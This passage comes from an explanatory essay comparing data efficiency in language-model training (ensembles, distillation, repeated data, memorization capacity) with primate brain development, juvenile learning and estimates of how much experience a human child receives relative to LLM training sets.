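The floor of 3.43 applies to a single network that keeps growing. Kim and colleagues found a lower floor by using the extra parameters for an ensemble, in which several networks start from different random values, see the same text in different orders, and have their predictions averaged. As they added networks of 300 million parameters each, the loss approached 3.34. An ensemble of three such networks had a lower loss than the estimated floor for a single network of any size.

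Eight such networks, with 2.4 billion parameters in total, reached a loss of 3.32 with settings chosen for ensembles. The fitted law predicts a loss of 3.45 for one network of 2.4 billion parameters. At least at this size, dividing the parameters among separate networks therefore lowers the loss much more than putting them all in one.

One explanation, which Kim and colleagues take from work by Allen-Zhu and Li, is that text usually contains several clues to the next token. A single network tends to learn to use only some of them, and networks with different starting points learn different ones. This may also be why ensembles work best when their members are slightly overfitted, since averaging partly cancels the mistakes peculiar to each member. Kim and colleagues got better ensembles by training each network for twice as many epochs, and with half as much weight decay, as would be best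 for a single network.

Letting both the number of networks and the size of each grow without limit lowered the estimated loss floor to 3.17. The standard recipe would need 5.17 times as much text to match that, though this figure is an extrapolation from other extrapolations. It would need 3.75 times as much text to match an ensemble that was actually trained, with five networks of 1.4 billion parameters each, and 2.09 times as much to match a single network of that size with better regularization.

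Baron and colleagues asked how best to divide a given compute budget among network size, epochs and ensemble members. As the budget grew, on 100 million tokens, the best size and number of epochs rose quickly then levelled off, and almost all further compute went to more members. Their ensembles kept improving up to 10²⁰ operations, the largest budget they tried, and reached a loss below 3.20. The best loss under the earlier recipe, which used fixed settings and one network, was 3.35.

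Running an ensemble takes a lot of computation, because every member has to process every token. Kim and colleagues therefore tried distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one. They had the eight-network ensemble generate text, mixed that text with the original 200 million tokens, and trained a new 300-million-parameter network on the mixture. Its loss was 3.36, compared with 3.57 for the best network of that size trained without distillation, so it kept 83% of the ensemble's advantage. When the teacher was a single 300-million-parameter network, a new network of the same size still reached a loss of about 3.43.

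The distilled network has 300 million parameters, yet it did better than the estimated limit for ordinary single networks of unlimited size. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that small networks do worse on scarce data because they lack capacity. Networks of this size can hold a better solution, but ordinary training did not find it. At least some of the benefit of extra parameters must come from making a good solution easier to find, rather than from storing more.

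### Q Labs' tenfold saving

Q Labs, an AI research company, runs an open contest on this problem. Entrants train on 100 million tokens of web text, with no limit on compute, and compete for the lowest held-out loss. In *NanoGPT Slowrun* (March 2026), Q Labs announced that an ensemble of 1.8-billion-parameter networks, totaling 18 billion parameters, had matched a standard model trained on a billion tokens. By the 20-to-1 rule, 100 million tokens are enough for 5 million parameters, so each network was 360 times the compute-optimal size.

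In *q0*, Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026) describe a similar ensemble in detail. They trained eight of the 1.8-billion-parameter networks for 32 epochs each, with heavy regularization, and got a loss of 3.048. Nanochat, a standard small language-model program, reaches a similar loss of 3.046 when trained on a billion tokens, ten times as much text as the ensemble used.

Only part of that saving comes from size, repetition or averaging. After a single epoch on the 100 million tokens, one of the 1.8-billion-parameter networks had a loss of 3.80, which nanochat needs about 230 million tokens to match. The network's design and optimizer probably account for much of this first factor of 2.3. Four epochs brought the loss to 3.37, equivalent to about 400 million tokens. Longer training, regularization and the ensemble supplied the remaining factor of 2.5. The design also passes each token through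 a block of ten layers five times instead of once, which adds computation without adding parameters.

Mandal and colleagues later raised the saving to 12.9-fold. They saved many versions of each network during training, trained each version partly to imitate the one before, and gave the more useful versions more weight in the average. The improvement in loss was small, from 3.048 to 2.987, but it looks large in tokens because the nanochat curve is nearly flat at that point, where 40% more text lowers the loss by only 0.08. Most of their results come from single runs, but the few they repeated agreed to within about 0.001.

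Adding networks to an ensemble isn't always the best use of compute. With a total of 256 training epochs, eight networks trained for 32 epochs each did better than sixteen trained for 16 each.

### Diffusion models and repeated text

Some researchers have proposed changing what the model predicts. A masked diffusion model predicts randomly hidden tokens from the visible tokens on both sides, instead of predicting the next token. Training hides different tokens in each epoch, so the same sentence presents a new problem each time and is harder to memorize.

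In 2025, groups led by Ni and Prabhudesai each reported that diffusion language models do better than ordinary ones when both train repeatedly on the same limited text. Xu and colleagues reproduced the result. On 100 million tokens, with 257 million parameters and the usual weight decay of 0.1, the diffusion model reached a loss of 3.60 and the ordinary model 3.88.

With much stronger weight decay for both, the ordinary model's loss dropped to 3.42 and the diffusion model's to 3.48. The losses were similarly close at 140 and 664 million parameters. Random hiding already protects a diffusion model from overfitting, so most of its original advantage came from comparing it with an ordinary model that had too little protection. The final figures don't show that ordinary models are better, because the loss reported for a diffusion model is an upper bound and its true loss may be lower.

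Random hiding seems to help a little beyond weight decay. When Xu and colleagues trained ordinary models to predict the next token from partly hidden text as well as from intact text, the loss fell by about 0.006 at 72 million parameters and by 0.03 at 1.4 billion. They estimate that this is equivalent to having about 1.3 times as much unique data. The larger model's score on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, rose from 45% to 55%, but random guessing would score 50%.

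### How much a parameter can store

Estimates of storage capacity help explain why overfitting is a problem for these models and not for Chinchilla. In *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), Morris and colleagues trained networks on random strings, which contain no patterns to learn, and found that the networks could store at most about 3.6 bits per parameter. In 2024, Allen-Zhu and Li estimated a capacity of about 2 bits per parameter for facts in made-up biographies when training presented each fact about 1,000 times, and about half that with 100 presentations.

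At a loss of 3.43, the model fails to predict about 4.9 bits per token, or about a billion bits across Kim and colleagues' 200 million tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a network of about 275 million parameters has room to memorize all of those bits, and one of 1.4 billion has room for five times as many. Chinchilla's training text, by contrast, held about 56 unpredictable bits per parameter, so Chinchilla could have memorized only a small fraction of the text and had to rely mostly on general patterns.

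A network with room to memorize its training data won't necessarily do so. The 1.8-billion-parameter networks in the Q Labs contest could have stored their training text many times over, yet they still predicted new text well. Once a network is large enough to memorize its data, regularization becomes essential, but more parameters can still be useful. This matters for any overparameterized learner, and some researchers think brains are an example.

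Morris and colleagues also found that double descent begins roughly where the information in the data exceeds the network's capacity. By that measure, the peak for 200 million tokens should be near 275 million parameters. Models trained with Kim and colleagues' standard recipe got worse as they grew from 600 million to 1.4 billion parameters, well past that size, so the textbook account of double descent explains only part of what happened. One likely reason is that training stopped long before those models had memorized all the data.

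### From millions of tokens to trillions

Most of these experiments used between 100 million and 2 billion unique tokens, while large developers train on 15 trillion or more. Kim and colleagues argue that their data savings should persist on larger datasets. Their curves for the standard recipe, regularized single networks and ensembles all fall at nearly the same rate as data grows, which implies a constant saving. But the curves stop at 1.6 billion tokens, less than one nine-thousandth of 15 trillion.

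Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, expect the value of repetition to shrink at scale. They trained models of 14 to 600 million parameters on up to 30 billion unique tokens and found that the cap on repeated data falls as the model grows and as the number of unique tokens per parameter rises. Muennighoff and colleagues had assumed that the cap was constant.

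According to the fitted constants, unlimited repetition of 100 million tokens can add the equivalent of about 30 times the original text for a model with 300 million parameters. The gain is only four times the original text for a model with 600 million parameters and 20 unique tokens per parameter, and about 0.6 times for a model with Chinchilla's size and ratio of tokens to parameters.

That last figure is a long extrapolation, and some evidence suggests it is too pessimistic. For Muennighoff and colleagues' 8.7-billion-parameter model, Qin and colleagues' constants predict that four epochs on 44 billion tokens should end with a loss about 2% higher than one epoch on 178 billion. The measured difference was 0.5%. The two groups used different text, so this isn't a clean test, but it is the largest direct comparison among these studies.

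The one test of ensembles on a larger model used Llama 3.2 3B, which Meta had already trained. Kim and colleagues trained it further on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text. Eight copies averaged together scored 40.6% on three sets of mathematics problems, compared with 39.2% for one copy trained on all 73 billion tokens of the same collection. About half of the improvement over ordinary training on the 4 billion tokens came from smaller batches and repeated epochs, and the rest came from averaging. Because the model had already learned a great deal, the test doesn't show what would happen in pretraining from scratch.

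Even if the small-scale results carry over, they apply only to developers with an enormous surplus of compute. Baron and colleagues give a rule of thumb for when a second network becomes worth training. On 100 million tokens, the threshold is about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations, roughly 7,000 times what the 20-to-1 rule would use. If the rule of thumb held for 15 trillion tokens, the threshold would be about 1.5 × 10²⁹ operations, still more than 2,000 times what the 20-to-1 rule would use.

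Relative to their training data, today's large models are far smaller than the networks for which Kim and colleagues saw the gains from extra parameters end. Their 1.4-billion-parameter network had seven parameters per unique token, whereas Llama 3 70B was trained on about 210 tokens per parameter. At seven parameters per token, a network trained on 15 trillion tokens would have 105 trillion parameters, about a hundred times as many as Kimi K2.

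## Brain size and the length of childhood in primates

Researchers can train networks of different sizes on the same text. Biologists cannot run the equivalent experiment, giving brains of different sizes the same childhood, so they compare species and observe what young animals can do before they breed. They focus mostly on the juvenile period, between weaning and first reproduction, which is long in primates. A female white-faced capuchin, a monkey that weighs about 2.5 kilograms, has her first infant at six or seven years old, and a Sumatran orangutan has hers at about 15.

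### Why learning might delay breeding

Late breeding needs explaining, because an animal that waits may die before it has any young. The need-to-learn hypothesis, which Ross and Jones described in 1999, attributes the delay to the time an animal needs to learn how to feed itself well. Some foods have shells or spines, or appear unpredictably, and an animal that knows how to deal with them eats much better than one that doesn't. Natural selection then favours a larger brain, because it can learn more. But learning these skills still takes years of practice. Meanwhile the animal has less energy for growth, and if it can barely feed itself, it can't also feed an infant. So it breeds later, and the delay is worthwhile if it then lives long enough to use its skills.

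Embodied capital theory is anthropologists' version of this idea for humans. As *Foraging and the importance of knowledge in Pemba, Tanzania* summarizes it, people spend their youth developing bodies and skills that later let them obtain high-calorie foods, live longer and provide for larger families.

If lack of skill delays reproduction in primates, at least one skill that adults depend on should reach the adult level only around the age of first reproduction. Fieldworkers can check this directly. If juveniles match adults in all such skills years earlier, lack of skill can't explain the delay.

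### Large brains and late maturity across species

Big animals have bigger brains and also take longer to grow, so simply comparing brain size with age at maturity would mislead. Wartel, Lindenfors and Lind (2019), in *Whatever you want*, found that body weight alone accounts for about 94% of the variation in brain size among 40 primate species. On their fitted line, a species twice as heavy has a brain about 1.6 times as large. Researchers therefore ask whether species with large brains for their weight also have long childhoods for their weight.

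Researchers also have to allow for shared ancestry. Chimpanzees and bonobos both have large brains and grow up slowly, but they probably inherited both traits from the same ancestor, so together they are closer to one piece of evidence than two. The method of independent contrasts deals with this by making one comparison at each fork in the family tree, to see whether the branch with the larger brain also matures later. Phylogenetic regression, now the more common method, fits a line through all the species but assumes that close relatives tend to deviate from it in similar ways, and estimates the strength of that tendency from the data.

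Joffe reported in 1997 that primates with longer juvenile periods have more non-visual neocortex (the brain's folded outer layer, minus the part that handles sight) relative to the rest of the brain. In 2006 Walker and colleagues analysed 67 primate species with independent contrasts, controlling for body size, lifespan and home range. *The degree of altriciality and performance in a cognitive task* (Chiappa, Singh and Pellicer, 2018) relates that Walker's team also found a link between the age at which growth ends and the share of non-visual neocortex. However, the team found no single cause of slow development. Lifespan was an important predictor of brain size in New World monkeys, and home range was in Old World monkeys.

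These links fit the need-to-learn hypothesis, but they would also appear if large brains took a long time to grow. The hypothesis would have stronger support if primates with difficult diets had both larger brains and later first births. Eadie (2015) reports in *Ontogeny of Foraging Competence in Capuchin Monkeys* that Ross and Jones did not find this pattern. Defenders of the hypothesis reply that learning may set the length of youth only in species with the most difficult diets, so an average over all primates could hide the effect.

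Even the basic correlation is fragile. When Wartel and colleagues repeated Joffe's analysis with updated data for the same number of species, the link was no longer statistically significant. They also tested every combination of six variables that might explain brain size, including age at sexual maturity as a stand-in for the length of the juvenile period. Of the 32 combinations that included age at sexual maturity, 30 showed no significant link between it and whole-brain size, and 21 showed none between it and neocortex size.

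The candidate explanations are hard to tell apart because they overlap, body weight leaves little variation in brain size to explain, and there are only 40 species. The same problems affect "Dunbar's number", the claim that the human brain suits a social group of about 150. With updated data and a correction for ancestry, Wartel and colleagues got 22, with a margin of error from almost zero to 310 million. They conclude that nobody can yet single out one of these hypotheses as the main explanation for primate brain size.

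Childhood and brain size may still be related, since later-maturing species had a larger neocortex in the combination of predictors that best predicted neocortex size. But explaining why large-brained primates breed late requires looking at what happens before they start breeding.

### What juveniles can already do

Eadie timed 608 bouts of fruit eating by 49 wild capuchins in Costa Rica, measuring how many bites a monkey swallowed per second spent searching for, picking and preparing the fruit. Capuchins suit the hypothesis well because they have large brains for their size, a long youth, and a diet that involves thorns, stinging insects and hard shells. Eadie scored each kind of fruit for the skill and strength it required and sorted the fruits into three levels of difficulty.

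| Age | Easy fruits (bites per second) | Medium fruits | Difficult fruits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 years | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.026 |
| 3–4 years | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.027 |
| 5–6 years | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.020 |
| 7 and over (adults) | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.067 |

The young monkeys did as well as the adults on easy fruits, but every younger age group ate difficult ones at less than half the adult rate. Adult males, which are about 45% heavier than females, ate difficult fruits no faster than females did, which suggests that strength does not explain the gap. Females aged five and six, which are almost fully grown, ate difficult fruits at about a third of the adult female rate, though there were few of them and the difference just missed statistical significance (p = 0.052).

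In the last column of the table, five-year-olds do no better than two-year-olds, although they should if years of practice made the difference. The rate stays flat throughout youth and then more than doubles. Eadie suggests that older juveniles may attempt difficult fruits when few are ripe, which would lower their average, or that practice helps only past some threshold. Rank might also matter, since adults could be getting the better fruit. There were too few fights to work out which monkeys outranked which, but male capuchins usually dominate females, so the males should have eaten faster if rank explained much of the gap. The study makes a fair case that eating difficult fruits takes skill, but it is weaker evidence that acquiring the skill determines when capuchins breed.

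The result was different in orangutans. They have the latest first births of any nonhuman primate, and they travel mostly alone soon after weaning, so they have to be able to feed themselves. *Development of foraging skills in two orangutan populations* (Schuppli, Forss and colleagues, 2016) compared 26 young orangutans with their mothers. Half of the young lived at Tuanan in Borneo and half at Suaq Balimbing in Sumatra.

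By the time they stopped nursing, at about six or seven, young orangutans at Tuanan ate 80 to 99% as many kinds of food as their mothers, whose diets included about 170 items. At both sites, juveniles that had begun to travel alone took routes as direct as their mothers'. They ate easy foods at adult speed just after weaning. They reached adult speed with difficult foods a few years later, still well before the age of first birth, which is 13 or 14 at Tuanan and 15 or 16 at Suaq. Juveniles ate the easiest foods faster than their mothers, perhaps because a smaller mouth suits small fruit.

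Their bodies, however, were far from fully grown. At weaning, a young orangutan's arms are about 75% as long as an adult female's, and it probably weighs about half as much. Growth continues until around the age of first birth. These growth figures are less certain than the feeding data because they come from photographs of only a handful of animals. Still, Schuppli and colleagues conclude that orangutans wait to reproduce because they need to grow.

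Learning does seem to affect an earlier milestone, the age of weaning. Orangutans at Suaq have a harder diet than those at Tuanan. They push sticks into tree holes to reach insects and into the fruits of one tree to get the seeds out, which the Tuanan orangutans don't do. The young at Suaq reached adult feeding rates two to three years later and stopped nursing one to two years later. This compares only two populations, and they belong to different species, but it is the pattern one would expect if mothers nurse until their young can manage alone.

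Most primates, like orangutans, seem to forage competently by about the time they are weaned. In the studies that Schuppli and colleagues review, this is true of squirrel monkeys, marmosets and several others. Young chimpanzees and gorillas also eat much as adults do by then, though chimpanzees take longer to master tools and cooperative hunting. Japanese macaques and hamadryas baboons do not reach adult performance until about the age of first reproduction, but they may lack strength rather than skill. One likely reason for the general pattern is that nobody feeds most young mammals after weaning, so a slow learner would starve.

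Humans are different because adults feed children for many years. Schuppli and colleagues treat humans as an exception, a species that starts reproducing before its foraging skills are complete. Hawkes (2023) disagrees in *Life history impacts on infancy and the evolution of human social cognition*, citing studies of hunter-gatherers in which size and strength explain the gap between children and adults better than teaching or long practice does. So researchers dispute whether even humans, who have the longest childhood, need that long to learn to find food.

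### The cost of building and feeding a brain

If something other than the need to learn skills delays adulthood in primates, energy is an obvious candidate, because an animal whose brain uses more energy has less left for the rest of its body.

In *Maternal investment, life histories, and the costs of brain growth in mammals*, Barton and Capellini (2011) compared mammal species using phylogenetic regression, controlling for body size. They found that species with larger brains at birth have longer pregnancies but don't nurse for longer, while species whose brains grow more after birth nurse for longer but don't have longer pregnancies. Each stage of brain growth is therefore linked to the length of the period when the mother supplies the energy for it. Larger-brained species also breed later, but that link was no longer significant once the analysis included the total length of pregnancy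 and nursing.

The length of the juvenile period itself had no significant link with adult brain size. That result counts against the need-to-learn hypothesis, though it was close to significant (t = 1.85, against a threshold of about 1.99), and it covers mammals in general, most of which don't have difficult diets that take years to master.

Other comparisons also suggest that food from parents matters. Chiappa and colleagues compared 31 species of birds and mammals on a test of self-control, in which the animal has to resist an obvious but useless way of reaching food. Species with longer parental care relative to their lifespan did better, but the study only measured care up to weaning or first flight, before the juvenile period begins. *Extended parental provisioning and variation in vertebrate brain sizes* describes how bird species that feed their chicks have larger adult brains than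 species whose chicks feed themselves, even though the self-feeding chicks hatch with better-developed brains.

A species can evolve a larger brain without a longer childhood. *The Expensive Brain* reports that among mammals that bear one well-developed infant at a time, as most primates do, species with larger brains take longer to mature. Among mammals that bear litters of helpless young, species with larger brains have smaller litters instead. A smaller litter leaves more food for each brain but adds no time for learning, so this pattern is easier to explain if energy, rather than learning time, limits brain size.

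Kuzawa and colleagues used brain scans to calculate how much glucose the human brain consumes from birth to adulthood (*Metabolic costs and evolutionary implications of human brain development*, 2014). Consumption peaks in childhood, when the brain's energy use equals 66% of the body's resting metabolism and 43% of the body's total daily energy requirement. The body grows most slowly at the same ages, and its growth speeds up until puberty as the brain's demand falls. Children may therefore grow slowly because their brains leave little energy for the rest of the body.

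This doesn't exclude learning, which may use part of the energy. A great ape's brain has reached its full size by weaning, but Schuppli and colleagues note that it goes on producing surplus synapses and removing many of them through the juvenile years. If experience helps determine which synapses survive, the brain may need so much energy in childhood because it is learning. Different parts of the brain may also develop on different schedules. *Why big brains?* cites earlier work on primates that found the size of the neocortex was most closely related to the length of pregnancy, and the size of the cerebellum, which helps control movement, to the length of the juvenile period. The cerebellum's link to the juvenile period could reflect years of practising skilled movements or just later growth.

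### Growth and the risk of dying

The biologist Eric Charnov proposed an explanation of late maturity that does not involve brains. As Hawkes explains it, a larger mother can put more into her offspring, which favors growing for longer, but each extra year of growth adds to the risk of dying before breeding.

A simplified calculation gives the best time to stop. Suppose animals die at a constant rate M, and an animal that survives to mature at age a will go on to produce F(a) offspring. Its expected number of offspring, counted from birth, is

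e^(−Ma) × F(a)

This is highest at the age where F′(a)/F(a) = M. The animal should keep growing as long as another year raises its later output by a larger percentage than its yearly risk of death. With a risk of 5% a year, it should start to breed when another year of growth would add only 5%. If the risk falls, the best age to start breeding is later. Shulman was referring to this compounding risk when he explained why animals don't take more years to learn.

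*The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages* notes that adults in hunter-gatherer societies die at lower rates than adult chimpanzees. If Charnov's argument is right, humans would therefore start breeding later than chimpanzees even if they had nothing to learn. Hawkes traces the lower death rates to grandmothers. In her account, when African climates became drier and more seasonal, older women could dig up tubers that small children weren't strong enough to extract. Their help let their daughters have their next baby sooner, which favoured women who aged slowly.

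In this account, large brains result from slow development. Hawkes relies on Barbara Finlay and colleagues, who found that mammal brains go through the same events in nearly the same order, but at very different speeds. A mouse completes 271 of these events in about 30 days and a human in about 1,000, and the slower schedule produces more neurons at each step. But a child is only about two years old 1,000 days after conception, so the finding may explain how slow development produces a large brain but not why people then wait another fifteen years or more to have children.

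Charnov's equation also describes the need-to-learn hypothesis if F(a) rises because the animal is becoming more skilful rather than larger. The two explanations differ over what is still improving in the last years before breeding. The orangutan study helps distinguish them because foraging skill had levelled off by then, while body size was still increasing.

Early competence therefore counts only against the claim that learning sets the age of first reproduction. It is compatible with both Charnov's model and the energy account, because in both an animal grows until it breeds, whether or not it already forages well, so it can't help choose between them. Neither account explains what the large brain is for. An organ that uses so much energy has to bring some benefit, and learning is a plausible one, even if the time it takes does not delay the first birth.

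### How young orangutans learn what to eat

A long youth gives an animal more experience, but it may not learn much from that experience on its own. To examine this, Howard-Spink, Tennie and colleagues (2025), in *Culture is critical in driving orangutan diet development past individual potentials*, simulated an orangutan growing up at Suaq, based on 22,547 hours of observation. The forest contains 262 kinds of food, and an adult eats about 248 of them. They counted a diet as adult-like if it included at least 223 foods, 90% of the adult number.

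Each simulated orangutan starts out knowing no foods. It visits about 27 feeding patches a day until it is 15. When it meets an unfamiliar food, the probability that it explores the food rather than moving on depends on its age and its company. It adds the food to its diet after enough explorations, and foods that are harder to prepare require more of them.

Young orangutans explore more when another orangutan is within ten metres and after "peering", which means watching closely while another animal feeds. In the wild, they explored the food in 68% of cases in the hour after peering, compared with 34% in the hour before. Howard-Spink and colleagues simulated 250 childhoods with both effects, 250 without peering, and 250 in which the young followed others to food but never fed close to them.

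| Social learning available | Foods known at 9 | Foods known at 15 | Adult-like diet by 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following, closeness and peering | 224 | 226 | 78.4% |
| Following and closeness | 213 | 214 | 1.6% |
| Following only | 152 | 154 | 0% |

The percentages overstate the importance of peering. Without it, the average orangutan learns only 12 fewer foods, but that leaves nearly all orangutans just below the cutoff. Without close company as well, the average falls by another 60 foods.

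In all three conditions, the last six years add only about two foods, although they include about 59,000 visits to feeding patches. Over its whole youth, an orangutan makes about 148,000 visits, or more than 500 for each kind of food. Most of its experience is repetition, and its diet is limited by how often it tries something new. The late years add so little partly because young orangutans explore less as they get older, a pattern Howard-Spink and colleagues took from data on wild orangutans.

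Some features of the simulation probably exaggerate the need for company. A real orangutan that knew too few foods might get hungry and explore more, as some captive-raised animals do after release, though it would risk eating something poisonous. Peering may also partly reflect a youngster's existing interest in a food, which it would often have tried anyway. Other features probably understate the need. All the simulated young still benefited from being led to food, and peering made them try a food without teaching them how to prepare it.

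With full social learning, the simulated orangutans reached an adult-like diet at an average age of 7.5, close to the age of 8.2 at which wild orangutans at Suaq become independent. This supports the idea that learning helps set the age of independence. It also means that age is a poor measure of useful experience, since two animals could visit the same trees for the same number of years and learn very different amounts.

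### Brains that fill up with other animals' knowledge

Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues (2018), in *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis*, modelled brain evolution with social learning at its centre. They simulated 50 groups of animals, starting with ten in each, for 200,000 generations. Each animal inherits a brain size, and its knowledge can't exceed that size. A brain with no knowledge only adds to the risk of death, which is 25% at size 50 and 100% at size 100. Knowledge lowers the risk and, in most runs, also improves the animal's chance of having offspring.

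An animal can learn alone, acquiring more knowledge if its brain is larger, or it can copy most of what its parent knows. It may then learn a second time, either alone or from other adults, preferring those who know the most. The tendencies to learn socially, to learn from adults other than the parent, and to choose knowledgeable ones all evolve along with brain size.

An animal that learns alone can use a larger brain immediately, but one that learns by copying also needs more knowledgeable teachers and time to learn from them, because a parent doesn't know enough to fill a brain larger than its own. A longer youth therefore benefits animals in large groups that have built up a lot of knowledge, and that knowledge supports larger brains.

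Muthukrishna and colleagues ran the simulation under many conditions and treated each outcome as a species. The correlation between brain size and the length of youth was 0.17 among species that learned mainly from others and −0.53 among species that learned mainly alone. The positive correlation disappeared when they looked only at species with a moderate reliance on social learning, so it came from the species that relied on social learning most heavily.

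The negative figure results partly from how they measured youth. The model has no years in it, so they used the chance of a second round of learning from other adults. An animal that spent the second round practising alone counted as having no extended youth, though a real capuchin practises alone when it works at a hard fruit. The positive figure is small. A correlation of 0.17 accounts for about 3% of the variation, and the figure they compare it with, 0.61 in real primates, comes from the work by Joffe that did not hold up with newer data. The second round of learning also adds no risk of death, so the model omits the main disadvantage of a long childhood.

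Even so, the model gives a clear reason why experience might limit brain size. Extra capacity is useless to an animal that has nothing to put in it. But this follows from the model's assumption that, in animals that copy others, the brain only stores what they learn, so a larger brain doesn't learn more from watching the same teacher. Kim and colleagues' distillation experiment suggests that neural networks are different, since some of the benefit of extra parameters came from making good solutions easier to find. If larger brains also learn more from each experience, they need less experience to be worthwhile than the model implies.

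### Experience as a limit on brain size

The biological evidence supports a limit set by a budget of time and energy, which learning has to share with other demands. A large brain requires energy and the mother's time, and probably slows growth. A primate also can't keep postponing reproduction without a rising risk of dying first. There is good reason to think that learning helps determine when a young orangutan can live without its mother, and some reason to think that young capuchins can't handle difficult fruits as well as adults do until they are old enough to breed. The evidence that learning sets the age of first reproduction across primates is poor.

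None of these studies measures what a larger brain would gain from the same experience. Species with larger brains also differ in body size, diet, lifespan and social life, and statistical controls can't make them equivalent to networks trained on the same text. The biology therefore doesn't support the stronger claim that a brain too large for its childhood would learn less than a smaller one. In *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis*, a brain can be too large to be worth having, but that is because Muthukrishna and colleagues built in a penalty for unused capacity.

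Shulman's comparison of a longer childhood to a longer training run is therefore only partly right. Some of childhood is training, but much of it is physical growth, which has no counterpart in a network whose size is fixed before training starts. A species that takes twice as long to mature may not need twice as much experience to make its brain worthwhile.

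## How much experience a child gets, counted against a training set

Estimates of how much data a childhood contains differ by a factor of millions, because some people count words, others count signals from the eyes, and others count only the information that changes what a person does. For comparison, Alibaba trained Qwen3 on 36 trillion tokens, one of the larger disclosed training sets. At the usual three quarters of a word per token, that is about 27 trillion words.

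### Words and waking seconds

Frank estimates that a child surrounded by talk hears about a million words a month, or 60 million by age five and more than 200 million by twenty. Someone who also reads two or three books a week from childhood on could reach 400 million by that age. Children who grow up with little speech around them hear closer to 100,000 words a month, or about 6 million by five and 30 million by twenty. Qwen3's training text is about 70,000 times as large as the keen reader's total at twenty, and 900,000 times as large as the lowest estimate for that age.

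Podcaster Dwarkesh Patel reached a similar figure in his June 2026 essay *The data black hole at the center of AI*, estimating that a person who takes in 2,000 words an hour gets about 200 million tokens between birth and adulthood. He compares this with "10s to 100s of trillions" of tokens for the leading models and calls the gap close to a million-fold. But the gap would be 50,000-fold at 10 trillion tokens and 500,000-fold at 100 trillion. A million-fold gap would require 200 trillion tokens, five times what Meta used for Llama 4 Scout.

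Other published ratios err in the opposite direction. A 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, *dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, compares 100 million words for a 12-year-old with tens of trillions of tokens for a leading model and puts the difference at roughly four orders of magnitude, but those figures differ by at least five.

At 16 waking hours a day, a person has been awake for about 400 million seconds by age 18. (Small children sleep more, so this is a slight overestimate.) A typical person gets about one word every two seconds. To match Qwen3's training set by 18, they would need 90,000 tokens every second.

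### What comes in through the eyes

The AI researcher Yann LeCun argues that language is the wrong thing to count, because children learn mostly by looking. *Model Distillation* (Le, 2025) reproduces an early version of his calculation. A four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours, and in that time two million optic nerve fibres, each carrying 10 bytes a second, have delivered about 10¹⁵ bytes. A large language model had trained on 10¹³ tokens, which LeCun rounded to 10¹³ bytes. He concluded that the child had seen 50 times as much data. The rounded totals give a ratio of 100, but at two bytes per token and without rounding it is 57, so his conclusion was about right.

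By November 2026, LeCun was giving different numbers. *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that he now puts the text at 20 to 30 trillion tokens of three bytes each, or roughly 100 terabytes (TB), and the flow through the optic nerves at 2 megabytes a second, or 115 TB over 16,000 hours. The child's total, previously fifty times the text, is now about equal to it, mainly because LeCun cut his rate for the eyes by a factor of ten.

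The lower rate is closer to the measurements. In *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) review recordings from guinea pig retinas, which Koch and colleagues scaled up to the million output fibres of a human eye. Koch's group got about 10 million bits a second, or 10 bits per fibre, whereas LeCun's first version assumed 10 bytes per fibre. The LessWrong essay adds only a fifth for the second eye, which sees mostly the same scene, and arrives at 300 TB by age 12. That is about four times the 80 TB it gives for a training set of 40 trillion tokens.

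The essay also gives a ratio of 15, based on counting only the unpredictable part of the text, about 4 bits per token instead of 16. That comparison is lopsided because it removes the predictable part of the text but keeps most of the repetition in what the child sees, such as the same kitchen every morning.

Much larger estimates usually count light reaching the eye rather than signals leaving it. *Data and "tokens" a 30 year old human "trains" on* puts a 30-year-old's total at about 31,700 trillion tokens, but a commenter objected that most visual data never reaches the optic nerve. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) estimates that the light-detecting cones in one eye have a capacity of 1.6 billion bits a second, while its optic nerve can carry 100 million at most.

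*On the efficiency of human intelligence*, a 2023 blog post, calculates that a three-year-old would need to have taken in 474,000 bits every waking second to match the 1.4 trillion tokens used to train Llama 65B. The eyes deliver more than twenty times that. For Qwen3, the same calculation gives about 12 million bits a second, almost exactly the LessWrong essay's estimate of what two eyes deliver.

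### Ten bits per second

Zheng and Meister focus more on how little of this information people use. A fast typist copies 120 words a minute, or 10 characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about 1 bit, so the typist handles about 10 bits a second. A memory champion who memorized a shuffled deck in 12.74 seconds took in about 18 bits a second. Rates for other tasks range from about 5 bits a second for memorizing binary digits to as many as 50 for recognizing objects.

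At 10 bits a second, a person takes in about half a gigabyte during waking hours by age 18. A hundred years without sleep would add up to less than 4 gigabytes. Qwen3's training text, counted at 4 bits per token, contains about 18 terabytes of information, about 36,000 times as much as the 18-year-old has taken in.

| What is counted | Person | Qwen3's training text | Which is larger |
|---|---|---|---|
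| Words heard and read by age 20 | 30–400 million | 27 trillion | Text, 70,000 to 900,000 times |
| Optic nerve signals by age 4, LeCun's early rate | 1,150 TB | 72 TB | Child, 16 times |
| Optic nerve signals by age 4, LeCun's 2026 rate | 115 TB | 72 TB | Child, 1.6 times |
| Optic nerve signals by age 12, rate based on Koch and colleagues | 300 TB | 72 TB | Child, 4 times |
| Information used in behaviour by age 18 | 0.0005 TB | 18 TB | Text, 36,000 times |

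The figure of 10 bits a second excludes a lot by design. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that it counts which key a person presses, because that changes the outcome, but not slight differences in how they press it. Xie and Alanwar report an objection from Sauerbrei and Pruszynski, who accept the limit for deliberate thought but not for the unconscious control of movement, which they think accounts for most of the information a person handles.

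Zheng and Meister doubt that people learn much more by unconsciously absorbing everything they see. They cite an experiment in which kittens grew up surrounded by vertical stripes. Allowing for head tilts, the kittens saw lines within a 40-degree range instead of the usual 180. A brain that had fully adapted to this would have learned log₂(180/40), or about 2 bits.

That calculation measures what is learned, which can be far less than the experience needed to learn it. Estimating a coin's bias to within about one percentage point yields only about 6 bits but takes around 2,500 tosses. So even if people deliberately take in about 10 bits a second, that figure is a poor estimate of how much data a brain learns from.

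### A brain with 20 tokens per synapse

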